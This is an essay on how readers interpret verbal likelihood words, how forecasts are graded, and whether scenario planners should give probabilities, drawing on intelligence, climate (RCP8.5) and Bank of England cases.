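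Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test with American intelligence reports, whose official scale has seven phrases with ranges that don't overlap. They randomly assigned 924 people to four formats and measured how much each person's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20%. If someone answered 1 to 15%, the two ranges would share ten of the nineteen points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

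| Format | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 32% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% |
| Definition appears when the cursor is over the phrase | 40% |
| Numbers in brackets after the phrase | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people who had a link to the table opened it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. Readers would probably use a glossary at the back of a scenario report no more often. Even when the range was printed in front of them, people gave a best estimate outside it 18% of the time.

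The definitions of likelihood words can differ between publishers. In American intelligence reports, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for anything above 66%. A 60% chance is therefore "likely" only under the American definition.

Professionals disagree too, even about words in their own bulletins. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked nineteen Scottish avalanche forecasters how many times out of 100 a person would trigger an avalanche when the scale calls it "likely" or "very likely". Their answers ranged from 8 to 64 for "likely" and from 28 to 90 for "very likely", so one forecaster's "likely" could be more than twice as probable as another's "very likely".

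Scenario writers most often use "possible", "could" and "might", which are among the hardest words to translate into probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a benchmark that combines 20 studies of human readers. On average, people in those studies took "possible" to mean 37%, but their answers clustered near zero and near 50%, so the average describes few of them. Some readers apparently take the word to mean "not ruled out", and others "as likely as not". A planner who writes that mass unemployment is possible will therefore alarm some readers much more than others.

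Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports the results of a 2026 online quiz with more than 5,000 participants. The phrase "realistic possibility" produced the most varied answers, although British officials define it as a 40 to 50% chance. When asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, participants split almost evenly. They chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical readers, but they were presumably more interested in such words than most people.

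The number of outcomes also matters. When psychologists showed 2,228 people probability distributions, the participants called the central range of outcomes "likely" even when its probability was low, and then overestimated its chance. This is a particular risk for scenario sets. If a planner gives four scenarios probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% and calls the first "the likely scenario", readers may think it has a better than even chance, although it has a 60% chance of not happening.

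Drafting a report with a language model may shift the meanings of likelihood words again. Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* reports that Mayank Kejriwal and colleagues tested several older models on 17 phrases and found significant differences from human readers on 13 of them. GPT-4 treated "likely" as a probability of about four-fifths, while people meant about two-thirds. Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, most of them newer, and found a closer match. These models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities and "possible" a much higher one, 51%.

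### What rounding costs

These experiments show that readers lose information when forecasters use words instead of numbers, but they don't show that the lost information was useful. A forecaster who says 72% may know no more than one who says "probable". Many foreign-policy analysts think so, and Friedman and colleagues tested the idea on 888,328 forecasts. These were made by 1,832 volunteers between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

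The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. They then rounded every forecast to the middle of a category, as if the forecaster had used words instead of numbers, and graded it again. They did this with three sets of categories. The set of two represents verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that a claim is more probable than not. The set of three represents low, moderate and high confidence, and the set of seven represents phrases like those on the official American scale.

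| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Average rise, official seven phrases | Average rise, three categories | Average rise, two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the best 2% of forecasters in each year. Rounding raised their Brier scores by a large percentage partly because their errors were small to begin with. If a forecaster says 97% about a hundred events and 97 of them happen, the Brier score is 0.029. Rounding to two categories turns each forecast into 75% and raises the score to 0.078, while rounding to three turns each into 83% and raises it to 0.048. The increase is the square of the distance that the forecast moved, so rounding most harms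 the scores of forecasters whose confidence is well founded. A few questions also pulled the averages up. The median rise for superforecasters was 142% with two categories and 55% with three.

Rounding forecasts to the seven official phrases reduced accuracy by less than 1% for most forecasters, which is a good reason to prefer a fixed verbal scale to letting analysts choose their own words. But Friedman and colleagues rounded as though every reader knew the exact middle of each category. Wintle's readers didn't, so real phrases must reduce accuracy by more than the table shows. Friedman and colleagues could not test the phrases directly, because nobody can tell whether an analyst who says "high confidence" means closer to 70% or 90%.

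The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before each question closed, so their record is weak evidence about scenarios set ten years ahead. Even good forecasters may not be able to tell 60% from 70% that far ahead. If so, a planner loses little by using a few broad probability bands, as long as their numerical ranges are published. A forecaster's education and skill with numbers did not predict how much precision was useful, but an hour's training in probability, which the project assigned at random, increased it, so the analysts Kent called poets could probably have learned to make more precise forecasts.

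### The clairvoyance test

A forecaster who gives an exact probability can still leave the event vague. Budescu and colleagues point to a statement by the climate panel that the Atlantic's overturning circulation is very unlikely to undergo a "large abrupt transition" this century. (This circulation carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth.) Readers who agreed on what "very unlikely" means could still disagree about which changes are large and abrupt.

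The two kinds of vagueness may also affect each other. Budescu's volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about the "most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a rise in sea level of no more than 4 metres. They may have thought the vaguer description was easier to satisfy, though the sentences also differed in other ways.

Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer and a founder of decision analysis, proposed a test for vague descriptions of events. A description passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, but will not make judgements for you, could say whether the event happens without asking what you meant. The sentence about the Atlantic fails, but a few questions can repair it. The numbers below are illustrations, and an oceanographer might choose others.

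1. *"The circulation will undergo a large abrupt transition this century."* The clairvoyant asks how large.
2. *"The circulation will weaken by half this century."* Half of what, and where? The flow differs from one latitude to another.
3. *"The flow at 26.5° north will fall to half its 2005–2014 average of about 17 million cubic metres a second."* For how long? The flow varies so much from day to day that one calm week might count.
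4. *"The flow there will average 8.5 million cubic metres a second or less over five consecutive calendar years."* This would include a slow decline over eighty years, so what happened to "abrupt"?
5. *"The flow there will average 8.5 million or less over five consecutive calendar years, and those years will end within ten years of a five-year period that averaged more than 14 million. All of this will happen by 31 December 2100."* The clairvoyant can answer.

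Unlike a clairvoyant, people will need measurements to answer the question. Those come from instruments moored across the Atlantic since 2004, which a government could stop funding. A usable version of the question therefore also names a source, such as the mooring project's published figures, and a substitute in case the project ends. Passing Howard's test is necessary but not sufficient, so systems that write forecasting questions also have to check for a usable source.

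The final version still needs a probability, but the planner has already had to make decisions in rewriting the forecast that the loose sentence hid. In this version, a fall of 45% doesn't count, and neither does a collapse that takes thirty years. A planner who objects to either exclusion learns that the criteria don't match what they meant.

### Grading loose predictions

When forecasters don't define what would make a prediction correct, graders have to decide afterwards, and they make different choices. Ray Kurzweil graded his own 147 predictions for 2009 and gave himself a success rate of 86%. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split the book chapter containing those predictions into 172 statements and had volunteers grade them. The volunteers rated about 42% true or weakly true and about as many false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. Alex Knapp, writing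 in Forbes in 2012, called the predictions "mostly inaccurate".

The gap comes largely from the wording. Kurzweil had written that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he defended this by noting that people carried them in shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins. A grader who thinks of a computer sewn into a jacket will mark the prediction false. The clairvoyant would have had to ask in 1999 whether a computer carried in a pocket counted as embedded in clothing.

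Even the number of predictions, 147 or 172, depended on who counted them. A sentence such as "most people will use portable computers, which will be light and have no moving parts" could count as one prediction or three, and splitting it changes the success rate if only some parts come true. Armstrong thought the result respectable for forecasts made ten years ahead. In 2020 he split Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and had 34 volunteers grade them. They rated more than half plainly false.

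Dan Luu, a software engineer, reviewed the records of several well-known futurists in 2022 and put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7%. He graded a different set of predictions from the 147 behind the 86% figure, so the gap reflects the choice of predictions as well as the strictness of the grading. It still shows that a success rate means little when the forecaster has fixed neither the set of predictions nor the grading standard. Luu found that most of the futurists did badly, but the economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect record, mostly from betting against other people's rash predictions. Both sides of a bet must agree beforehand on what counts as winning, so Caplan's outcomes were clear, but his success also owes much to caution, which Popper would not have rewarded.

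In a 2019 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser asked how well people have forecast events at least ten years ahead, and concluded that he could not tell from the historical record. Many of the forecasts he found were too imprecise to judge, and forecasters had rarely said how confident they were. Graders also rarely had a simple forecasting method to compare the forecasts with, so even a correct forecast might have been easy to make.

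A well-known list from 1967 illustrates all of these problems. Herman Kahn, who had insisted that scenarios are not predictions, and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel of judges thought about 80% of the items on computing and communications had come true, and fewer than half in other fields. Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident if "very likely" meant over 90%, but if it meant the 70% that many of Budescu's readers had in mind, they did well on computing and communications and poorly on the rest.

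### What a partial hit hides

The investor Nathan Benaich and his colleagues set stricter rules for the forecasts in their annual State of AI Report. Each report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which they grade in the following report. They try to name an event, a threshold and a deadline in each prediction, never edit the wording afterwards, and publish a reason for every grade. They have graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses.

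The success rate is 48% if only hits count, 57% if each partial counts as half a hit, and 67% if partials count in full. The scoring rule mattered most for the predictions from 2025, of which two were hits, five were partials and three were misses. Their success rate is 20%, 45% or 70% under the same three rules.

Benaich's team scores a prediction as partial, worth half a point, when it had the right direction but failed a specific condition. The event may have been the wrong size, the trend may have come through a different company, or a figure may have approached a threshold without crossing it. All these errors get the same score, though predicting that a company would raise $10 billion when it raised $9.9 billion is a much smaller error than naming the wrong company to lead a trend. Anyone grading a detailed scenario, as people have done with the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, must repeatedly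 decide how much credit to give partly correct predictions.

A partial can also reward a forecaster for predicting something that everybody expected. Suppose a trend has a 90% chance of continuing and a 20% chance of doing so through one named company. Someone who predicts that the company will lead the trend has a 20% chance of a hit and a 70% chance of a partial, so the expected credit is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55. Benaich's team achieved about the same rate with half points. The team's 33 full hits are far more than a 20% chance each would produce, but the hypothetical example shows that half points can add up to a respectable score without any insight.

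The full hits are also hard to interpret, because the predictions came without probabilities. The team argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, since most of its predictions concern unusual events. If an informed outsider would have given each prediction a 30% chance, about 21 hits would be expected, and 33 would be impressive. If the outsider would have said 50%, 34 or 35 would be expected, and 33 would be ordinary. Readers can check every grade and still not know which percentage is right. The team has fixed the outcome criteria but not the missing probabilities.

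### When strict criteria miss the point

The objection to strict criteria is that they can mark a perceptive forecast wrong and a foolish one right. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. The 2019 edition counted this as a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Readers who had acted on the prediction would have been better prepared than those who dismissed it after the miss.

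Strict criteria can also fail, by counting a forecast as correct when its explanation is wrong. If a forecaster had said in 2017 that automation would push American unemployment above 10% by the end of 2020, with the official unemployment rate as the only test, the forecast would have been counted as correct in April 2020. Unemployment passed 10% that month because Covid-19 had closed much of the economy, and automation had almost nothing to do with it.

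Forecasters can reduce both kinds of error without returning to loose wording. A writer who expected chips to enter the trade war but was unsure when could have given a 25% chance by 2019 and a 70% chance by 2022. The slow arrival would then have hurt the forecast's score only slightly for the first date and helped it for the second. For the automation forecast, the criteria could have required that unemployment rise most in the occupations that bought the most automated equipment, so that unemployment caused by a pandemic would not have counted.

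Where no statistic captures the idea, the criterion can be the judgement of a panel of named experts. "AI will have changed office work profoundly by 2030" fails Howard's test, but "at least four of five named labour economists, asked in January 2031, will agree that AI has changed office work profoundly" passes it, because the clairvoyant can foresee their votes. The economists may disagree about what "profoundly" means, and the forecaster has to allow for that in the probability. But the forecaster no longer decides, after seeing the result, whether the forecast came true, which was the main problem with Kurzweil's pockets.

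These remedies do not fully answer the objection. The futures that matter most, such as whether a government keeps its citizens' trust, are often the hardest to define, and forecasters who must write checkable questions may favour share prices and election results because those are easy to check. Tetlock has described this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A planner who accepts the trade-off can still add a paragraph on what the questions leave out. If the forecasts turn out wrong, the planner can also argue that they were broadly right, as Benaich's team could about the chips, provided that the misses are still recorded.

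## The case for leaving probabilities out

Many scenario planners refuse on principle to say how probable a scenario is, even when they could define exactly what would count as the scenario coming true. Millett gathered their reasons in his 2009 review, mostly from planners at Shell, SRI International and Global Business Network, a firm that Peter Schwartz and his closest associates founded in 1988. Schwartz had learned the method at SRI and Shell, and his book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) became the standard text.

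Millett thinks probabilities are often useful. He has a stake in this view because he helped develop scenario software that calculates them, first at the Battelle research institute and then at his own company. His replies draw on more than 100 projects, but he gives no record of how accurate the probabilities were.

### An open list of futures

Anyone who spreads 100% across four or five scenarios is claiming that nothing else can happen. That works for a roulette wheel, whose outcomes can all be listed, but over the next thirty years people will invent and decide things that no planner has imagined. Shell avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s for this reason, according to *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, by the management scholars Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde. They share Shell's view and go further. They think the future is undetermined as well as unknown, since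 people can change their behaviour on a whim. They quote Keynes, who wrote "We simply do not know" in 1937 about the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead.

This is a good argument against scenario probabilities that have to add up to 100%. Wheatcroft and colleagues recommend adding a "something else" scenario to cover the remainder, but Shell's planners could fairly ask how anyone can estimate the probability of something nobody has thought of.

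The argument is much weaker when the forecast is of a quantity. Derbyshire and colleagues use the example of a mining company that sells rare-earth metals to battery makers and wants to know how many electric cars people will buy in five years' time. Its planners set the lowest plausible figure at 20 million and the highest at 100 million. Whatever anyone invents in the meantime, sales will be below 20 million, above 100 million or in between, so a planner can give a probability to "above 100 million" without having imagined every way it could happen.

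Planners in Schwartz's tradition would pair car sales with a second uncertain quantity, such as an interest rate between −2% and 15%, and write one story for each of the four combinations of extremes. To choose the extremes, they have to ask what is still plausible, which is already a judgement about likelihood. Derbyshire and colleagues point out that a team that feels very unsure can set a wider band, and that the width affects how likely sales are to fall outside it. A team that wrote "we see a one-in-ten chance that sales will fall outside 20 to 100 million" would only be disclosing a judgement it had already made.

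Derbyshire and colleagues also object that a probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In their example, Miss Julie, who bets on tennis, gives each player a 50% chance in a match between two players she knows to be equally good. She does the same in a match where she has heard only that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which. Derbyshire and colleagues therefore propose ranking uncertainties by Keynes's *evidential weight*, roughly the amount of relevant evidence a person has, instead of by probability.

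Miss Julie's 50% does omit information, but she could supply it by giving more probabilities. For example, if one player wins the opening set easily, she should raise that player's chances somewhat in the even match and to near certainty in the other. She could also use a range of probabilities, as defenders of imprecise probability suggest. Evidential weight is useful to report alongside a probability, but it gives little reason to leave the probability out.

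### Rare events without a record

In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* (2010), the British forecasting and judgement researchers Paul Goodwin and George Wright reviewed statistical models, expert judgement, expert panels and prediction markets. They concluded that all have fundamental weaknesses when an event is rare and its effects are large, because forecasters have few similar events from which to estimate its probability and few later ones against which to check the estimate. They advised organisations to protect themselves against damaging surprises, stay in a position to gain from good ones, and challenge their own thinking. They saw scenarios as one way of doing that, though they also found fault with scenario planning.

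Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance each year that war will close a particular shipping strait, and another gives 2%. After thirty years without a closure, the first has given that record a probability of 74% and the second 55%, so the record favors the first by a Bayes factor of less than 1.4. A shipping company that trusted the second forecaster would have been willing to pay twice as much for insurance as one that trusted the first, and nobody could have shown that this was a mistake.

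A record can still expose a poor forecaster of rare events, but only if it is very long. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, and those probabilities are right, twenty or more of the events would happen only about once in 300 attempts. An insurer or an intelligence agency could build such a record, but a body that publishes five scenarios every few years could not.

Millett replies that probabilities don't have to come from past frequencies. Because "nobody has data from the future", he recommends Bayesian probabilities, which to him means starting from knowledge and intuition and revising the figure as news arrives. A planner can use this method to state a probability for a rare event, but Millett doesn't show that anyone should trust the figure, so Goodwin and Wright's objection to exact small numbers stands.

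A rough probability may still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a port could spend £2 million on a barrier that would prevent a £100 million loss. If the port cares only about average cost, the barrier is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 2%. Engineers who cannot tell whether the chance is 4% or 8% can still say it is above 2%. If they cannot say even that, their uncertainty is still useful to know about, because the port should then decide on other grounds, such as whether it could survive the loss.

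### False precision and the favourite scenario

Wack disliked numbers more than most. Millett quotes a former colleague at Shell who remembered him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". Wack thought managers relied on financial forecasts to avoid thinking for themselves, and he wanted stories that would unsettle them. Schwartz and others in this tradition feared that a figure such as 35% would look like a measurement when it was only an opinion. They also feared that managers would read the most probable scenario and ignore the rest, though the least probable one might pose the largest threat.

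Probabilities can suggest false precision, but planners can avoid this by rounding, for example to "about one in five" or "between 10% and 30%". Such rounding reduced accuracy very little for most of the volunteers in Friedman's study.

In Millett's experience, managers pick favourites even when scenarios have no probabilities. He reports that teams and executives drift towards the scenarios they find "most interesting", which tend to reflect the company's culture and its wishes. He argues that probabilities force them to look at likely scenarios they would prefer to dismiss. In Kleiner's story, managers brushed aside Gruel, the scenario of the dot-com crash, though they had been given no percentages. Neither account shows that a percentage would have changed anyone's mind, but both suggest that leaving percentages out doesn't stop managers from favouring some scenarios and dismissing others.

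Some of these planners tell managers to treat all scenarios as equally likely, so that the company prepares for each one. That advice assigns probabilities, and they depend arbitrarily on how the writer divides up the scenarios. With four scenarios, each gets 25%. If the writer splits one of them into two versions, each of the five gets 20% and the split scenario now has 40% in total, although nobody has learned anything about the world. A company can prepare for an improbable disaster without treating it as equally likely, by weighing the damage as well as the chance.

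Arie de Geus and others from Shell's tradition valued scenarios for bringing a management team together. In their experience, Millett reports, teams can agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable each is, so demanding numbers could divide the team just when it needs to act together. Such agreement can hide wide differences, as it did when Sherman Kent's colleagues approved the same wording while disagreeing widely about the odds. A team can publish its spread of estimates without settling on one. But Millett accepts that an argument over percentages may spoil a workshop meant to get directors talking. He recommends probabilities only where a team has the time and budget, is comfortable with the idea, and works in a company that values numbers.

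### Forecasts that change the outcome

The last objection, which more data would not remove, is that the outcome depends on choices readers have yet to make, and the forecast can influence those choices. Governments may be alarmed and cut emissions if scientists announce a 60% chance that they will double, but may relax if the announced chance is 5%.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for a forecast's effect on the outcome. Suppose the chance of doubling would be 60% if nobody published a forecast, and each ten points in the published figure frightens governments enough to reduce the true chance by five. Publishing 60% would lower the true chance to 30%, so the forecast would be wrong because people believed it. Publishing 40% would lower the true chance to 40%, matching the forecast. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent figure exists for election forecasts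 as long as people respond smoothly to the published number.

If people respond to a forecast only above some threshold, there may be no probability that stays correct once published. Suppose governments act only when the published chance is 30% or more, and that their action cuts the true chance from 50% to 10%. Any published figure of 30% or more then makes the true chance 10%, and any lower figure leaves it at 50%, so no single figure can be correct. But the forecaster can publish two probabilities, 50% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act. These are the figures a minister needs when deciding whether to act. Millett makes a similar point about companies, which can use probabilities to work out what would have to change to make the future they want more likely.

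An engineer designing a sea wall has no effect on global emissions, and so has to take account of what governments will probably do. People often forecast the choices of governments and voters, and although many of these forecasts are bad, few people think they are impossible in principle. The objection therefore justifies giving conditional probabilities to readers who control the outcome, but it is a poor reason to give other readers no probabilities at all.

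### The climate panel's scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for emissions in the twenty-first century and gave none of them a probability. A year later it used them to project that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that policymakers needed to know how likely the top of that range was. He warned that if experts did not estimate the probabilities, people who knew less would make up their own.

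Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, whereas scenarios describe societies that make choices. They thought Schneider's approach risked replacing honest uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

Schneider's warning came true within months. In *Science* in 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated all 35 of the scenarios with complete data as equally likely, combined them with the uncertainty about how the climate responds, and calculated a 90% chance that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9°C if governments did nothing to limit it. Equal weights were hard to justify, because 17 of the 40 scenarios belonged to a single family, called A1. Counting all 40 equally gives that family more than 40% of the probability simply because modellers had written more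 versions of it. Grübler and Nakicenovic were right to be suspicious of numbers like these, but because the panel refused to give any, people who had not written the scenarios supplied them instead.

The Representative Concentration Pathways, which followed in 2011 and also had no probabilities, were a test of the fear that numbers make readers fix on one future. Their designers chose the levels of radiative forcing first and left the economic stories for later. Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026) that the highest pathway, RCP8.5, represented roughly the 90th percentile of the published scenarios in which nobody tries to limit climate change, and that it was never a likely outcome, even without climate policy.

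Many researchers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were what would happen without climate policy. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) describes the misuse of outdated scenarios in climate research as pervasive. The NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, who defends the high scenarios, also complains in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that consultants and banks have used projections from the next generation of scenarios "as if they were real predictions". So readers did fix on a single, extreme future even without probabilities. A published estimate of, say, 5% would not have prevented every misuse, but few authors could have described a 5% scenario as business as usual.

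### Whether the highest scenario was wrong

In April 2026 the scientists who design these scenarios replaced them. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, wrote that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the arrival of climate policy, and recent emissions. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compared the old and new scenarios using the same simple climate model.

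| | Old highest scenario (SSP5-8.5) | New highest scenario ("High") |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 | about 7,600 billion tonnes | about 3,820 billion tonnes |
| Central estimate of warming by 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C |

On 16 May President Trump declared on social media that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, pointed out that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios and had made no such admission. They added that scenarios are not predictions, so calling them "wrong" misrepresents them. Science Feedback's *What is RCP8.5?* makes the same defence, and Gavin calls the update routine and says scientists had planned it for years.

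Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and long-standing critic of RCP8.5, rejects both the president's and the scientists' accounts of how the scenario became implausible. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, he compares it to a projection of his son's height. His son grew from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16, and at that rate would have been nine feet tall at 28. He stopped at six foot two, but not because his father had seen a doctor and made sure he ate well. Pielke argues that the modellers should have known in 2011 that RCP8.5 was just as unrealistic, because it required about five times the world's proven coal reserves and assumed that solar panels would stop getting cheaper at the rate they had for decades.

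The point about solar power is strong, because the modellers could have seen the trend at the time. The point about coal is weaker than Pielke suggests. Proven reserves are the deposits that companies can extract profitably at today's prices and with today's technology, so they can grow when either changes. The comparison with a teenager's height is also poor, since doctors know far more about how boys grow than anyone knew in 2011 about the energy system of 2100. Global emissions had just risen by 30% in a decade. Chris Smith, one of the scientists behind the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that the scenario had been plausible around 2010 and that changes in the world had since made it implausible.

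Hausfather and colleagues accept part of each account. They agree with Pielke that climate action does not account for the whole difference of about 1.7°C between RCP8.5 and the new medium scenario. They estimate that progress in policy and technology has reduced expected warming by 2100 by about 0.7°C, from the average of about 3.5°C in scenarios without new climate policy to about 2.8°C in the medium scenario. They say it is impossible to determine precisely where the world was heading. Their estimate also treats the average of the published scenarios as the expected future, much as Wigley and Raper did, so it depends on which scenarios modellers happened to write.

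The disagreement over whether RCP8.5 was wrong is partly about how probable a scenario must be to count as plausible. As a description of what would follow from very high emissions, RCP8.5 cannot be wrong merely because emissions stayed lower. But it was also presented as plausible, and that claim can be wrong. Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", which is a claim about probability without a figure. If "non-negligible" means at least 1%, Pielke has to show that the evidence available in 2011 put the chance of RCP8.5 below 1%, which would be hard. If it means at least 10%, most of his opponents already agree with him, since Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had always been a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

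Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities because, they say, the recent studies that do so for emissions need methods and judgements that many researchers don't share. They do provide a partial ranking, since they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in the middle. According to Hausfather, they also warn readers not to treat the medium scenario, in which governments keep their 2025 climate policies, as the most likely one.

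Climate scientists attach probabilities to how the planet would respond to emissions, but not to what people will do. Using 841 versions of the simple climate model, Hausfather gives a 90% range of 2.2 to 3.9°C for warming by 2100 under the medium scenario, and a one-in-four chance that it will pass 4°C by 2150. This division is sensible for a government deciding its own emissions policy, but the engineer with the sea wall needs both kinds of probability.

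### Removing the fan at the Bank of England

The Bank of England has stopped publishing probabilities with its inflation forecasts. Its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to keep inflation at 2%. For decades, the Bank published a central forecast inside a *fan chart*, whose shaded bands showed how likely inflation was to end up in each range.

In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after inflation had risen far above its predictions. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, recommended eliminating the fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, told readers little that the Bank could not say more directly, and received little public attention. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast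 and to keep describing uncertainty, for example by publishing its past forecasting errors.

Bernanke's strongest evidence concerns the assumptions behind the forecast. The Bank's staff had to assume that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected and that the government would do only what it had announced. In August 2022 they therefore assumed that ministers would do nothing to reduce the burden of soaring energy prices, although people generally expected help. This produced a forecast of high inflation and a long recession. Probability bands around such a forecast give precise odds for a situation that hardly anyone expects. This is a better false-precision argument than Wack's because the problem is the assumptions rather than the use of numbers, so it is a reason to choose better assumptions.

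The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. Oxford Economics (2024), a consultancy, agreed with the ones about the forecasting process and wrote that it had always been baffled by the Bank's preference for the "flawed" fan chart over scenarios. King's College London's *A new e-book collects leading economists' reactions to the Bernanke Review* describes other economists' qualified support for more emphasis on scenarios and their mixed feelings about the end of the fan chart.

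In April 2026, with a war in the Middle East disrupting energy supplies, the Bank of England went further than Bernanke had advised and published a *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) with three scenarios and no central forecast.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak oil price per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Oil price at the end, mid-2029 | $72 | $81 | $92 |
| Further rises in wages and prices in response | none | modest | strong |
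| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

There was a good case for leaving probabilities out. Nobody knew how long the war would last, and a single line on a chart might have suggested that the Bank did. The scenarios also showed how interest rates might respond. Simple policy rules implied that rates would have to be much higher in Scenario C than markets expected, which readers could learn without knowing how probable C was. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, said that most of the reaction was positive.

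But the Bank's report still gave some indication of its views on likelihood. It published an inflation forecast for the next six months, including 3.3% for the third quarter, and explained that the forecast was consistent with Scenarios A and B but that inflation would be higher under C. The BBC (2026) reported that the Bank gave no probabilities but that its governor, Andrew Bailey, placed more weight on Scenario B. Readers therefore knew that officials favoured some scenarios over others, but not by how much.

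In a June speech, *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) argued that a central bank cannot really do without a central forecast, because nobody can construct a high or low scenario without some idea of what it is high or low compared with. He said the same of probabilities: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." He warned that if the Bank doesn't describe its central view, markets and commentators will supply one. Taylor shared some of Bernanke's criticisms of the fan chart, such as its mixture of statistics and ad hoc judgement, but thought the idea itself was sound.

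Taylor then said that A and B were near the middle of the distribution and C was far out in the tail. Bank staff had set C's energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile, judging by the prices of options (contracts that pay out if energy prices pass a given level). A reader who gave the three scenarios equal weight would have expected inflation to peak at about 4.5% on average. A reader who gave C a 10% weight and split the rest equally would have expected about 3.9%, a difference that matters to anyone negotiating a pay rise or fixing a mortgage.

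The 95th percentile is only partial guidance because it describes energy prices, while Scenario C also includes strong rises in wages and prices. Taylor showed that three assumptions about energy and three about wages and prices make nine combinations, of which the Bank had published three, pairing low with low, middle with middle and high with high. Options prices are also imperfect measures of probability, since buyers may pay extra for protection against a crisis. Even so, readers learn much more from "about one in twenty that energy prices will be this high or higher" than from "Scenario C".

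Taylor suggested that the Bank could publish such guidance regularly and vary the number of scenarios. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, had pointed out that with an odd number, people tend to assume the middle one is central. These were Taylor's own opinions, and others on the committee might disagree. But the case for leaving out probabilities was unusually weak here. The list of possible futures may be open-ended, but the price of oil is a single figure, and options traders had put a price on the rare event. The Bank's forecasts can influence interest rates, but the Bank says it cannot influence global energy prices, so publishing a probability for them would hardly have changed the outcome.

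The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) again includes a central projection alongside the scenarios, much as Bernanke had recommended. The Bank later calculated weights for its scenarios.

### When no number is the right answer

A scenario doesn't need a probability if nobody uses it in a way that depends on one. Climate modellers run very high emissions partly because strong warming stands out from natural variation, and partly because they need enough models to reach 4°C to average the results at that level. Gavin gives another example. None of the ice-sheet models in one comparison melted Greenland as fast as it was really melting, even with the emissions of RCP8.5, so exaggerated emissions may give a more realistic result in a model that responds too weakly. None of these uses depends on how probable the emissions are. Similarly, once a company has decided to spend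 a day rehearsing a crisis, it can find out whether its plans work without knowing how probable the crisis is.

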